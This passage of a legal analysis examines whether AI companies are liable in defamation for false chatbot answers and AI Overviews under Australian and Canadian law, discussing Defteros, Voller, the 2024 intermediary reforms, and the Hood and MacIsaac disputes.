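Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson reasoned that Google had not written, encouraged or hosted the article. A search result refers the user to something elsewhere. Someone who gives directions to a newsagent, or even walks the customer there, has not published the magazine the customer buys. The judges found Abella's reasoning in *Crookes* compelling, but did not adopt her remarks on free expression and the benefits of the internet.

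Justice Gageler agreed with them but added that a person who supplies a link might be a publisher of the linked page if the text around the link entices the reader to click. He cited an 1894 English case about a man who sat pointing continuously at a defamatory placard.

Justices Edelman and Steward reached the same result for a different reason. In their view, someone who helps another person to publish is liable only if they share an intention to publish. Google expected users to click on some of its results, but it had no more common purpose with *The Age* than with any other website in those results.

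The dissenting judges, Keane and Gordon, thought this understated Google's part. Google's software continually gathers pages, identifies those that look like news and ranks them by what the user probably wants. Its business depends on people finding something worth clicking. Keane compared Google to a person who reads a newspaper aloud to someone who is blind, and who takes part in the publication by helping them. Gordon called running such a system "the antithesis of passivity", and noted that Google had won cases in America by arguing that designing its search engine involves evaluative judgment. She also considered the English snippet decision inconsistent with Australian law.

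Nobody in *Defteros* disputed that Google publishes its own search results. The judges disagreed only about whether it also publishes the pages it links to. Edelman and Steward distinguished publishing a selection of results and snippets, "which the appellant does", from conveying what is on someone else's website. The decision therefore gives Google little help when the complaint is about the words on its own results page. Several Australian states have since passed laws exempting search engines from liability for automated results, though that protection is limited.

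### Automation without human input

English and British Columbian judges have asked whether a human helped produce the words. An AI company has a good initial argument under this test. Binns and Edwards observe that ChatGPT's answers are just as automated as Google's snippets, that nobody reviews them as they appear, and that OpenAI would find it similarly hard to guarantee that the same words won't reappear. The company also doesn't choose the user's question. If human input is all that matters, neither an AI Overview nor a chatbot's answer has a publisher at common law.

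But the snippet in Eady's case copied text that a person had written on the web and pointed to it. His reasoning fits an AI Overview best when the system quotes a sentence from the angry client's blog beside a link. It fits less well when the Overview confuses Ines Harrowby with her namesake, because no page makes that accusation against the accountant. The hardest case for the operator is a chatbot that answers from its training alone and invents the theft, because nobody has written the accusation at all.

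Even an accurate summary could make the company liable. Eady accepted that the compiler of a catalogue could be liable for a note that spells out an accusation, and an AI Overview of the client's blog is such a note. The company's only answer is that no person chose the words. It is not obvious why this should excuse a summary that would be actionable if a librarian had written it, since the reader learns the same thing either way.

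Binns and Edwards reject the premise behind the test, that algorithms act in unforeseeable ways of their own. They call this an "automation fallacy", because owners deliberately program and tune their algorithms towards commercial goals. Beach had made much the same argument about search engines. The point applies with some force to AI systems, because a developer trains its model to reply in fluent, confident prose, and Google decides which searches produce an Overview and where on the page to put it.

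Under strict liability, an AI company cannot defend itself by showing that its model was not working as intended when it called Harrowby a thief, although that fact might help in an American court. A newspaper that accidentally drops the word "not" from a report of an acquittal is likewise liable, even though it did not print what it intended.

The criticism does not settle every case, however. A telephone network also works as its owner designed it, yet telephone companies do not publish their customers' conversations. The design shows only that the company is responsible for the system. Whether the company is also responsible for the words depends on what the system does to them, and a language model, unlike a telephone line, composes them.

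*Metropolitan* and *Niemela* are also weaker authorities than they may look, because a single judge decided each case before any trial. Binns and Edwards think *Metropolitan* is now questionable even for search engines.

### Taking part in the communication

Australian courts ask whether the defendant took part in communicating the words. An AI Overview appears to meet that test easily, because Google puts the words on its own page and the user reads them there. In *Defteros*, it counted in Google's favour that a person who follows a link leaves the search results for a different site, whereas someone who reads an Overview may never leave. The same is true of a chatbot's answer, even if only one person reads it.

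Keane's example of reading a newspaper aloud comes from a dissent, but the majority did not dispute that someone who conveys the contents of an article publishes it. They denied only that Google had done so. An AI Overview that accurately summarises the blog post about Harrowby does convey the post's contents. A company could not rely on *Defteros* merely because it also supplied the link.

*Defteros* would still protect Google against a claim over the linked page, unless the summary enticed people to open it. An Overview that says a court convicted Harrowby, and cites a page, gives readers a good reason to click. Google might then be a publisher of the page as well as of its own summary, on the reasoning in *Duffy*, which would add to its liability if the page were libellous. If the page accurately reported the trial, readers who opened it would see that the summary was wrong.

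Edelman and Steward's reasoning gives the operator one more argument. They hold that even the person who performs the act of communication must intend to communicate, and in their dissent in *Voller* they would have held the media companies responsible only for remarks that were really comments on the news stories. An operator could argue that it intends to convey only certain kinds of answers. But the operator built its chatbot to answer questions like whether Harrowby has a criminal record.

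The requirement of a common intention is more useful to a developer that licenses its model to another company and has no part in running the service.

### Knowledge after a complaint

A complaint has a different legal effect in England and Australia. Under *Tamiz*, a host that was not a publisher could become one after receiving a complaint. In *Defteros*, Kiefel and Gleeson said it was "incorrect in principle" to consider notice when deciding who had published something, and thought it relevant only to the defence of innocent dissemination.

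Both approaches were designed for words that somebody else had written. Because another person had put up the verse, the golf club's managers could become responsible for it by leaving it there. If a court decides that an AI company is the author of what its model writes, the company is liable from the moment someone reads the answer, and prompt action after a complaint can only limit the damage. To rely on its ignorance, the company must first persuade the court that it is a secondary publisher. Australia's statutory defence, which Gordon quotes, is available only to someone who "was not the author or originator of the matter".

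Suppose the company succeeds in this, and Harrowby sends it a complaint. The trial judge in *Defteros* thought a week was a reasonable time for Google to act, but Google only had to remove one web address from its results, and a false sentence in an AI Overview has no such address. If the system took the accusation from the client's blog, Google can stop it from using that page, much as it would remove a search result. If the system misread the trial report, blocking the report would suppress an accurate article and might not correct the error. Google may instead have to stop generating Overviews for searches that include her name.

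A chatbot's operator could block answers about anyone called Ines Harrowby, but this would also block true statements about her namesake. Binns and Edwards expect name-based filters to fail some of the time. In *Metropolitan*, Eady relied on similar difficulties in finding that Google had not acquiesced in the libel. Google could not have suppressed every mention of a scam without damaging its search engine, but it can withhold an AI Overview and still show the ordinary results. A chatbot can likewise decline to answer a question about a private person's criminal record and still answer other questions.

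Courts have said less about what a complaint must contain. Google argued in *Defteros* that a complaint should at least identify the defamatory meanings and explain why no defence could succeed. Justice Gordon thought this impractical and unfair to most claimants. In her view the request from Defteros's firm was enough, even though it falsely said that he had sued the publisher and that a court had found the article defamatory. The request gave the article's web address, so a Google employee could have read the article. The majority did not need to decide the point.

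Harrowby could send the operator her question, the date and a copy of the answer. The next user might phrase the question differently and get the same accusation in new words. No court in the search-engine cases decided whether a complaint about the first answer also gives the operator notice of the second.

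## Brian Hood's complaint against OpenAI and Australian law

In March 2023, Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, accused OpenAI of defaming him in a chatbot's answer. The dispute ended without a ruling. Australian legislatures have since rewritten part of the law that would apply to such a claim, though mainly with social media posts and search results in mind.

### The whistleblower and the false conviction

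In 2005 Hood, then chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials to win currency-printing contracts. He alerted the authorities and was never charged with a crime. Hood told The Courier, a newspaper in Victoria, that the court case lasted nearly a decade and ended in guilty pleas and heavy fines.

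Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, in November 2022. According to a Reuters report on ThePrint, members of the public told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party. Hood said the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some with the correct names, dates and places, but included the false claim that he had spent 30 months in jail for the bribery he had exposed. The model had perhaps connected his name with the scandal and the scandal with guilt, as with Lemley and trade secrets. The correct details made the false ones more dangerous, because a reader who checked some of them would have had more reason to believe the rest.

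### The concerns notice

Each Australian state and territory has its own defamation statute, but all follow a common model. Under section 12B of New South Wales' *Defamation Act 2005 No 77* (2005), nobody can sue without first sending the publisher a concerns notice and, in most cases, waiting 28 days. The notice must specify where the publisher can find the statement, set out its defamatory meanings and describe the serious harm it has done or is likely to do. The sender must also enclose a copy of the statement if practicable.

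Hood's lawyers sent their letter on 21 March and gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the errors. The dispute became international news before that period ended. On 5 April, Prakash (2023) described it in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* as possibly the first defamation case against a bot. Hood said even working out which company to write to had been difficult. OpenAI ignored the letter at first. After several reminders, it replied in what he called an "aggressive, non-cooperative way", relying on a small notice on its website that ChatGPT was not fully accurate.

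The statute's example of a location is a web address. A chatbot's answer usually has none, so a notice about one may look incomplete. If the company considers the notice too vague, it can ask for more detail, and a complainant who does not provide it within 14 days is treated as not having sent a notice.

In court, a claimant can also rely only on the meanings stated in the notice or substantially similar ones. Suppose a woman complains that a chatbot called her a thief, and the chatbot then tells another user that she belongs to a criminal gang. She would probably need to send a second notice and wait another 28 days before suing over the second answer.

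The waiting period gives the publisher time to offer to make amends. The offer must cover the complainant's expenses and normally includes a correction, and it may include compensation. If the complainant accepts and the publisher carries out the offer, the claim ends. A publisher that has given the material to other people must ordinarily also offer to take reasonable steps to warn them. A chatbot's operator may be better able to do this than a newspaper, which cannot trace everyone who read an article, because the operator may have records of which accounts received an answer. Since the 2024 reforms, however, a publisher of online material may offer to block access to it instead of correcting it or warning its readers, so an operator could offer to block the answer without telling the people who had already read it that it was wrong.

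### A settlement or a withdrawal

Accounts differ on how the dispute ended. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, reported that OpenAI had quietly settled and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed the company agreed to remove the false content. Hood told The Courier that he had dropped the case, largely because he could not afford the tens of thousands of dollars it would have cost. By then, OpenAI had corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI agreed only to remove the content, and Hood mentions no payment.

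By fixing the answers, OpenAI also reduced the damages Hood could expect, which he said made the cost of a trial hard to justify. He thought anyone who did sue would need financial backing. Section 35 caps damages for injury to reputation and feelings, reserving the maximum for the most serious cases. The cap was originally A$250,000 and had risen with average earnings to A$421,000 by July 2020. A claimant can also recover proven financial losses and, in some cases, aggravated damages, but section 37 rules out punitive damages. Even if Hood had won, he might have had to ask an American court to enforce the judgment under the SPEECH Act.

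### Publication after *Voller*

If Hood brought his claim today, OpenAI would have little chance of persuading a court that it had not published the answers. In the *Voller* case, about readers' comments on Facebook, the High Court of Australia required only "a voluntary act of participation" in communicating the statement. The media companies had compared themselves to people like the managers of the golf club in *Byrne v Deane*, but the court rejected the comparison, five judges to two. The companies had set up the pages themselves, and comments brought them readers and advertising revenue.

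OpenAI's position is weaker than that of the media companies, which did not supply the words at issue. OpenAI offered the public a service that answers questions, and that service generated the answers about Hood. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors helped it defeat Mark Walters in Georgia, but they would not help it dispute publication in Australia, because liability there is strict.

The judges cited *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002) for the idea that publication requires both a publisher who makes the material available and someone else who has it available to read and understand. In that case, the High Court concluded that online defamation ordinarily takes place where the reader downloads the material. So when a resident of Hepburn Shire reads a false answer about the mayor, OpenAI publishes it in Victoria, wherever its computers are.

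### Serious harm and the number of readers

The serious harm threshold in section 10A is a more promising defence for the operator. A judge decides whether the claimant has met it, usually before trial if either side asks, and can dismiss a claim on the written pleadings if the harm they describe is not serious enough.

OpenAI could argue that a private answer usually reaches one person, who may doubt it, check it and forget it, and that the people who contacted Hood had at least thought to ask whether the story was true. Hood would answer that a bribery conviction is among the worst things a voter can believe about a mayor, and that several people had apparently received similar answers within months of his election. He probably had the better argument, but he would have needed evidence from people who had read the answers. Answers his lawyers obtained by testing ChatGPT would show what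 other users were likely to see, but not that anyone else had thought less of him.

The operator is most likely to know how many users received an accusation. Section 10A lets a judge postpone the question of harm until trial in special circumstances, such as when it overlaps with other disputed issues. A claimant could reasonably ask for a postponement, or for early access to the operator's records, since otherwise the operator benefits from being the only one with the evidence.

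Simon Newcomb, a partner at the law firm Clayton Utz, told Information Age in June 2026 that an Australian defamed by an AI Overview would have "a decent claim" but would face some hurdles, including proving what other people saw when the wording varies. The operator can also argue that fifty differently worded accusations, each shown to one user, are fifty small publications, none of which did serious harm. A claimant would reply that readers remember the accusation and not its wording. No Australian court appears to have decided how to add up harm from generated answers.

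Section 9 bars most companies with ten or more employees from suing for defamation. Smaller ones must show that they have suffered, or are likely to suffer, serious financial loss. A firm like Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar installer, might be too large to sue even if it could prove its loss with the cancelled contract.

Newcomb suggests that the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading conduct in trade, might be more useful against AI Overviews. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, agrees that an Australian court could hold a search engine liable under it. In RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), Paterson adds that a disclaimer alone does not protect a company from liability for misleading conduct. But section 19 of the law exempts much of what a business publishes in the course of providing information. The exemption mainly protects news media, but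 an AI company would have good reason to claim it too.

### The statutory defence of innocent dissemination

Section 32 of the defamation statute protects a "subordinate distributor", its term for a secondary publisher. The defendant must prove that it published the statement only in that role, and must meet much the same conditions about knowledge and negligence as under the common-law defence. OpenAI had a fair argument on knowledge for answers people read before Hood complained, because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes but probably didn't know about this one.

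OpenAI would have had more trouble showing that it was a subordinate distributor. A company does not qualify if it was the first or primary distributor of the matter, was its "author or originator", or had "any capacity to exercise editorial control" before first publication.

Section 32(3) helps the operator somewhat on the first condition by listing businesses that do not become primary distributors merely because of the service they provide. These include booksellers, librarians and operators of systems through which material is "retrieved, copied, distributed or made available in electronic form". A chatbot could be such a system, especially if it searches the web before answering. But the list does not affect whether the company originated the text or could have controlled it.

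An operator gains little from showing that no employee reads the answer first, because the statutory test is only whether it had the capacity to exercise control. The operator chooses how to train or instruct its model and can place a filter between the model and the user. OpenAI used some method of this kind to stop the older ChatGPT from answering questions about Hood. It did so only after he complained, but nothing suggests that it lacked the technical ability before then.

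The operator might compare itself to a radio station broadcasting a live programme. Such a station is on the statutory list if it has no effective control over the person speaking, but that excuse requires another speaker. An older High Court case, *Webb v Bloch* (1928), is less favourable to an operator. A solicitor had composed a defamatory circular for his clients and helped to distribute it. In *Voller*, the judges explained that he was a primary publisher because he had taken part from the outset. An AI company also takes part from the outset, since its system composes the answer it delivers. The company can reply that the solicitor knew what he was writing, but the statutory words "author or originator" do not require knowledge.

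### Exemptions for conduits, storage and search engines

The 2024 reforms protect companies that Australian law would otherwise treat as publishers of other people's material. They apply to a "digital intermediary", which section 4 defines as a person who provides or administers the online service used to publish the material, "other than an author, originator or poster of the matter". A poster is someone who uses the service to communicate the material to others. If a user pastes a chatbot's answer into a social network, the user is the poster and the network is a digital intermediary for that post.

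Section 10C exempts three kinds of service. A conduit service mainly gives people access to the internet or carries their data, as an internet provider or email service does. A caching service mainly keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission, and a storage service mainly lets users keep files remotely. The company must prove that its role went no further. It loses the exemption if it did any of the following:

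- "initiate the steps required to publish the matter"
- "select any of the recipients of the matter"
- "encourage the poster of the matter to publish the matter"
- "edit the content of the matter"
- "promote the matter"

A chatbot does not fit the exemption in section 10C because, although it may carry data and store old conversations, people mainly use it to obtain answers, and its operator does more than keep or transmit them. An official explanation of the New South Wales bill, posted on the blog barnoldlaw (2023), describes the exemption as applying "only very narrowly" because it protects a company even after a complaint. The internet provider that carries a chatbot's answer to a user's phone can rely on the exemption, as can a cloud service where the user saves a copy.

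Google has a better initial argument under section 10D, which exempts a search engine from liability for its search results if its role was "limited to providing an automated process" for the user to generate them. An AI Overview is automated, and the user triggers it by searching. But section 10B defines a search result as one "limited to identifying a webpage on which content is located", which it may do by giving the page's title, a link, an extract or an image. A sentence the system composed is not an extract, and an Overview is meant to answer a question, even if it also identifies pages. If an Overview only quoted a few lines from one page beside a link, Google might persuade a court that it was still a search result.

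A chart by the law firm Bird & Bird places autocomplete suggestions and sponsored results outside section 10D. If a two-word suggestion falls outside the definition, a paragraph of generated prose should too.

The difference matters because the search exemption, like the one for conduits and storage, applies even if the company knows that the material is defamatory. Suppose the angry client's blog accuses Harrowby of theft, and a Google search displays both a snippet from the blog and an Overview repeating the accusation. If she complains about both and Google ignores her, it would still be exempt for the snippet, but it would need a defence for the Overview if the Overview falls outside section 10D. Google might also lose its exemption for the blog itself. Section 10D covers a linked page only if Google's part in publishing it was limited to the automated search, and an Overview that encourages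 people to open the page arguably goes beyond that.

### The complaints-based defence

Section 31A is designed for services such as social networks, which do more than store or transmit material. It gives a digital intermediary a defence if users had an easily accessible way to complain when the material appeared. If the claimant then complains in writing, somebody must take "reasonable access prevention steps" (removal or blocking) within seven days, if any are available. The complaint need only identify the claimant, the material and its location, and state that the claimant considers it defamatory. The claimant can defeat the defence only by proving that the intermediary acted with malice in setting up or providing the service.

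On its face, the new defence would let a chatbot operator set up a complaints form, block answers about the claimant within a week and owe nothing for the harm already done. Under section 31A(5), a company also doesn't lose its status as a digital intermediary merely by detecting or blocking unlawful content that other people publish through its service. By Hood's account, OpenAI ignored his first letter and fixed the problem only after repeated reminders, so its conduct in 2023 would still not have met the defence's requirements. The defence would not have applied to his case anyway, because the transitional rules in New South Wales' *Defamation Amendment Act 2023 No 36* (2023) limit it to publications after the reforms began.

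An operator that responded faster would still have to show that it was a digital intermediary, which again depends on whether it was the author or originator of the answer.

### Who originates a generated answer

The operator's best argument is that the answer has no author, because an author must be a person and no person composed it. The operator would then be only the company that provides the service, and would qualify as a digital intermediary by default, because the definition excludes only an author, originator or poster. The company could add that a victim can still get the answer blocked within a week, and that legislators would probably not want to deny a prompt, responsible company a defence that they gave to social networks.

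The argument depends on treating "originator" as another word for "author". In ordinary English, a company can originate a text that no employee wrote if the text first came into existence through the company's own system. The background to the reforms supports this reading. The NSW Department of Communities and Justice said the review was about intermediaries' liability for third-party content, and used "originator" for the person who first creates the content. Bar News' *Defamation Act reforms* (2024) likewise describes the changes as concerning third-party content. Section 23A, which the same reforms added, covers court orders to help claimants identify and locate posters. Such orders make sense if a claimant who fails against the intermediary can pursue whoever wrote the accusation, which is impossible when a model invented it.

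An operator would also struggle to argue that the user is the originator, because a question about Harrowby's record contains no accusation. This argument is weak under Section 230 for the same reason. If the user instructs the chatbot to call her a thief, serious harm is unlikely unless the user passes the text on.

The operator's argument is stronger when the system accurately repeats the client's blog post, because a human made that accusation. But the statute refers to the originator of the "matter", and section 4 defines matter as the thing communicated, such as an article, a report or a letter. A newspaper that summarises a blog in its own words is the author of the summary, even though the allegation came from the blogger. A court could treat an AI Overview the same way. If the system displays the blogger's exact words, the operator can more plausibly claim that it only distributed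 them.

A company that both develops and operates a chatbot is probably the originator of what the chatbot generates. Newcomb reaches a similar conclusion, saying that the protections for platforms that pass on other people's information do not apply to "new content". A company that runs a chatbot on a licensed model could argue that the model's developer is the originator. But it would still have to explain its own instructions to the model and its choice to offer the service, and a victim could sue both companies.

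Under section 39A, a claimant who wins against one defendant can ask the court to order a digital intermediary outside the case to block the material, even if the intermediary would not be liable. If Harrowby wins against the blogger, she could seek such an order against the company hosting the blog. Oddly, she probably could not get one against an AI company that was the originator of its own summary of the post, so she might have to sue it separately.

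An operator that cannot use any of these protections can still use the defences open to every publisher, including truth. The section 30 defence protects information given to someone with an interest in receiving it, as long as the publisher acted reasonably. A landlord asking about a prospective tenant has such an interest, but someone asking out of curiosity may not. To show that it acted reasonably, the operator would have to show how it tested its system and handled complaints, so the court would examine some of the same evidence as an American court deciding negligence.

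### Where the reforms apply and what has followed

The new exemptions and the complaints-based defence took effect in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory on 1 July 2024. By Lawyers' *Defamation law* (2024) reported that every other state except South Australia would follow. Victoria, where Hood lives, did so that September. According to iTnews' *ACT moves on "digital intermediary" amendments*, South Australia was the only state that had not agreed to the changes, and it was reviewing them further.

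The Northern Territory government proposed a bill in 2025 to adopt the intermediary reforms, according to the Northern Territory Parliament's *Explanatory Statement Defamation Legislation Amendment Bill 2025* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether that bill, or equivalent laws in Queensland, Tasmania and Western Australia, had come into force by December 2026. Where the reforms do not apply, a search engine's operator must still rely on *Defteros* and section 32 or its local equivalent. The delay matters less for a chatbot's operator, which probably would not qualify for the new protections.

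As of December 2026, no Australian court appears to have ruled on whether an AI company is liable for defamatory output, and no such claim seems to have become public since Hood's. The Federal Court mentioned AI hallucination in a defamation case in September 2026, but the dispute was over whether a claimant could withdraw an admission on the first day of trial. Carolino (2026) reports in *Federal Court rejects AI hallucination argument in defamation case* that the opponent objected that the claimant's explanation was a hallucination from the AI he used to write his court papers. The judge found the explanation plausible and allowed the change.

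The federal parliament has created a different right to sue chatbot providers, for harm caused by breaches of an online safety duty. Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) reports that this right will begin 12 months after the law receives royal assent.

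## Ashley MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google and Canadian law

Ashley MacIsaac, a Juno Award-winning fiddler from Nova Scotia, sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 over an AI Overview that allegedly called him a convicted sex offender. He dropped the claim five months later, before a court had ruled on any part of it. MacIsaac had identified a reader who acted on the false statement, which Brian Hood had not done, and he also argued that Google had designed its product badly.

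### The cancelled concert and the $1.5 million claim

MacIsaac was due to play at Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), his statement of claim says the concert was cancelled after members of the community complained. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that he learned of the error when the First Nation confronted him with the Overview. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly.

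The Overview allegedly said that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The word "mixup" in the National Post's headline suggests that the system attached another person's record to his biography.

Google said in December that AI Overviews change often and that it uses examples of errors to improve them, according to Particle News' *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google over AI summary that falsely labeled him a*. MacIsaac said in his claim that the company had neither admitted responsibility nor apologised.

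MacIsaac sought 1.5 million Canadian dollars. Newswav's *Canadian musician sues Google after AI Overview falsely claimed he was a* reports that he claimed $500,000 each in general, aggravated and punitive damages. General damages compensate for injury to reputation, which a Canadian court presumes. The other two depend on how the defendant behaved. Under *Hill v Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995), a claimant must prove malice to obtain aggravated damages, and punitive damages require conduct so oppressive that compensation alone would not punish it enough. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an award of $1.6 million, half of it punitive, to a prosecutor whom the church had falsely accused of misconduct. MacIsaac's figure was therefore high but not unheard of. Strict liability could have won him only the $500,000 in general damages, and for the rest he would have had to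 show that Google did something worse than make a mistake.

On 29 July 2026 MacIsaac filed a notice of discontinuance to end his lawsuit. He gave no reason in the notice, which is standard (105.9 The Region, 2026). Neither he nor Google had responded to requests for comment when The Canadian Press (2026) reported the news on 19 August. They may have settled, or he may have decided, like Hood, that a trial would cost too much, but no public evidence supports either explanation.

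### Foreseeable republication

MacIsaac argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the Overview. People who defame someone are not usually responsible if others choose to repeat the statement. However, the original author can be liable for a repetition that they authorised, or that was the natural and probable result of the first publication. The Supreme Court of Canada described these exceptions in *Breeden v Black* (2012), which concerned press releases about the newspaper owner Conrad Black that Ontario newspapers had repeated.

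This theory suited the facts because it did not require everyone who complained about the concert to have searched for MacIsaac's name. One of them could have seen the Overview and told the others. MacIsaac would have had to prove that Google published the Overview to a first reader, that this reader passed on the accusation, and that Google could have expected this to happen. The last point looks easy to prove, because someone who reads that a visiting performer is on a sex offender registry is quite likely to warn the organisers. To prove the first two, he would have needed witnesses from the community, or at least a dated copy of the Overview.

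The theory would have made Google liable for more of the damage, but MacIsaac would still have had to prove the original publication. Google would probably have relied on *Niemela*, though that British Columbia trial ruling about snippets would not have bound an Ontario judge.

Ontario's Libel and Slander Act might have helped a little with proving publication. The Act treats defamatory words in a broadcast as published, and its definition of broadcasting covers writing sent to the public by cable. Wills notes that even the closest case does not analyse whether these provisions apply to internet intermediaries. If they did, a claimant might not have to prove that anyone read an Overview, but would still have to show that Google was responsible for it.

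MacIsaac had better evidence of harm than Mark Walters, because the only person known to have read ChatGPT's statements about Walters did not believe them. The First Nation took the accusation against MacIsaac seriously enough to cancel a concert. Canada has no serious harm threshold, so he did not need this evidence to bring the claim, but it would have mattered when the court set the damages.

### Defective design

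MacIsaac also argued that Google was liable because it had designed AI Overviews defectively. This theory treats the Overview as a faulty product, and American scholars have developed it further than Canadian courts have. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, describes an article by Brown that applies products liability to AI-generated defamation.

Outside Quebec, Canadian product liability is mostly a branch of negligence. A claimant who alleges a defective design must usually show that it created a substantial risk of harm and that the maker could have adopted a safer one at reasonable cost. MacIsaac would therefore have had to identify a safer design that Google should have used, because showing that the Overview was false would not have been enough.

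Google could plausibly check that two pages concern the same person before combining them, have a second model compare each accusation with the page it cites, or show no Overview when a search for a named person brings up allegations of a crime. To prove that one of these safeguards was a reasonable alternative, MacIsaac would have needed expert witnesses and probably Google's internal records of similar errors. Google would have answered that the safeguard would have missed this error or blocked too many accurate summaries. It might also have pointed to its efforts to improve accuracy, as OpenAI successfully did in Georgia.

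The theory turns a strict-liability claim into one that depends on whether Google took reasonable care. A newspaper that checks a story five times and still gets it wrong is liable in defamation unless it has a defence, but it may well win a negligence case. MacIsaac would have taken on much the same burden that defeated Walters, even though Canadian defamation law does not impose it.

He still had good reasons to plead the design claim. If a judge had accepted that Google published nothing because no person chose the words, the defamation claim would have failed. The design claim concerns decisions that people at Google did make, such as launching the feature, placing it above the search results and choosing its safeguards. Insisting that the words came from software would have put more pressure on Google to explain that software. Evidence that the company knew about a dangerous flaw and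 did not fix it would also have supported the claim for punitive damages.

The main legal obstacle would have been proving a duty of care. A claimant in negligence must have a close enough relationship with the defendant, so people are not liable to everyone their carelessness harms. In *Young v Bella* (2006), a professor in Newfoundland read a first-person account of child abuse in a student's term paper and suspected that it was a confession. The student, Wanda Young, had copied it from a textbook and left out the footnote. The university reported her to child protection officials without asking her about it, and her hopes of becoming a social worker collapsed. The Supreme Court of Canada restored a jury's award of more than $800,000 for negligence, rejecting the argument that only defamation law could compensate her for the harm to her reputation.

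Young's case closely resembles MacIsaac's, since the university had also attributed someone else's story to the wrong person. But Young was its student, and Google had no such relationship with MacIsaac. A judge might hesitate to hold that a search company owes a duty of care to everyone whose name appears on the web. MacIsaac could have answered that the duty need only cover people described as criminals in the system's output, and that the harm to them is obvious. A court would probably still have been cautious, because such a duty would let claimants avoid the defences that defamation law gives to publishers.

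*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a better-known Canadian chatbot case, would have given MacIsaac only limited help. As Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself* recounts, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot had given a customer incorrect information. But that customer had relied on the answer himself, whereas in MacIsaac's case the First Nation relied on the Overview. If the First Nation lost money by cancelling the concert, its claim would look more like the one in *Moffatt*. Wills' *Care for Chatbots* identifies hurdles even for such claims, including the question of who makes a representation when a model generates the statement.

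### Innocent dissemination and other defences

Canada's common-law provinces have no statute like Section 230. They also have no modern statutory version of innocent dissemination, so judges apply the common-law defence. In *Crookes*, the Supreme Court of Canada cited the English case *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900) for that defence.

The publishers of a book about an African expedition learned that the book contained a libel and placed notices in trade papers asking for copies back. Mudie's, one of the largest lending libraries in England, received those papers but missed the notices and lent out copies. One of its directors testified that the library employed nobody to check its books for libel because it was cheaper to risk an occasional lawsuit. The Court of Appeal upheld a verdict against the library.

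Under the Mudie's decision, a distributor can lose the defence without knowing about the libel if it ought to have known. Google's general awareness that Overviews contain errors would probably not have been enough to defeat the defence, since a library also knows that some books are libellous. Repeated complaints that the system was confusing people with similar names would have been closer to the notices that Mudie's missed. This assumes that Google counted as a secondary publisher.

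Canadian judges have not settled how this defence works online. Wills notes that the judge in *Baglow v Smith* (2015), an Ontario case about a message board, recognised that suing anonymous commenters is impractical. This is a reason to hold the board's operator responsible, and the reason is stronger when a model made up the accusation.

Google might also have used the defence of responsible communication on matters of public interest, which the Supreme Court created in *Grant v. Torstar*. It protects a publisher from liability for a false statement if the publisher proves that it tried diligently to verify the statement. The Court had journalists in mind, who can telephone the person they are about to accuse. Google's system did not contact MacIsaac, so the company would have had to argue that an automated check was enough.

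Canadian common law also has a defence, similar to Australia's section 30, for giving information to someone with a legitimate interest in it. Wills discusses how this defence might apply to language models. A community that has hired a musician arguably has a legitimate interest in knowing whether he has abused children, but Google does not know why someone searches for a name. A claimant can also defeat the defence by proving malice. Malice often depends on whether the publisher honestly believed the statement, so a court would have to decide whose belief counts, as in Starbuck's case.

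### Wills on opinions and training data

Wills's "Libel via Language Models" examines a difference between how English and Canadian law treat opinions. Suppose a chatbot reads an accurate report that Ines Harrowby filed two clients' tax returns late, and calls her a careless accountant. Under England's Defamation Act 2013, the defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. This test was written for human commentators. A chatbot's operator will rarely have any opinion about Harrowby, so the test could leave it with no defence. Canadian courts instead ask whether any person could honestly express the opinion on the proven facts, a test the Supreme Court set out in *WIC Radio v Simpson* (2008). The operator could plausibly rely on this defence, provided Harrowby did not prove malice.

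This would not have affected MacIsaac, because an Overview that reports a conviction is stating a fact.

Wills also considers a more radical possibility, that including a libel in a model's training data might itself count as publication. Under the usual definition it does not, because a model can be trained on the text without anyone reading it. But Wills thinks such a rule could be justified because a model trained on a claim that someone is a cheat may associate that person with other bad qualities. An employer's AI system might therefore mark Harrowby down as a job applicant because its training data included the angry client's blog, without showing anyone the accusation. The defendant would normally be the developer, but could be whoever compiled the data and offered it to the developer.

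The idea addresses a real harm, but it would require courts to greatly stretch the meaning of publication. Harrowby would also struggle to prove that one blog post had changed the system's assessment of her. The right to correct personal data, which exists in both countries, seems a more natural remedy.

### The trade agreement with the United States and Mexico

Canada has accepted one international obligation that resembles Section 230. In Article 19.17 of their trade agreement, in force since July 2020, Canada, the United States and Mexico agreed that, when determining liability for harm, they would not treat the supplier of an interactive computer service as the provider of information that it merely stores, transmits or makes available. The rule does not apply if the supplier created or developed the information, even in part.

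A footnote allows each country to comply through existing legal doctrines as its courts apply them. Canada implemented the agreement without enacting a statutory immunity because it considered its existing law sufficient. The article does not by itself give Google a defence in an Ontario court, because treaties do not change private rights in Canada unless legislation implements them. A judge could still consider the article when developing the common law.

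Even then, Google would face the same difficulty as under Section 230, because a system that attributed another man's convictions to MacIsaac at least helped to develop the accusation.

### Ontario's proposed reforms

In March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, the Law Commission of Ontario's *Defamation Law in the Internet Age* proposed a new defamation statute. The report recommends that online platforms not count as publishers when they "passively host third party content". Platforms would instead have to pass complaints on to the author and take the material down if the author did not respond. Barriston Law gives the deadline as two days.

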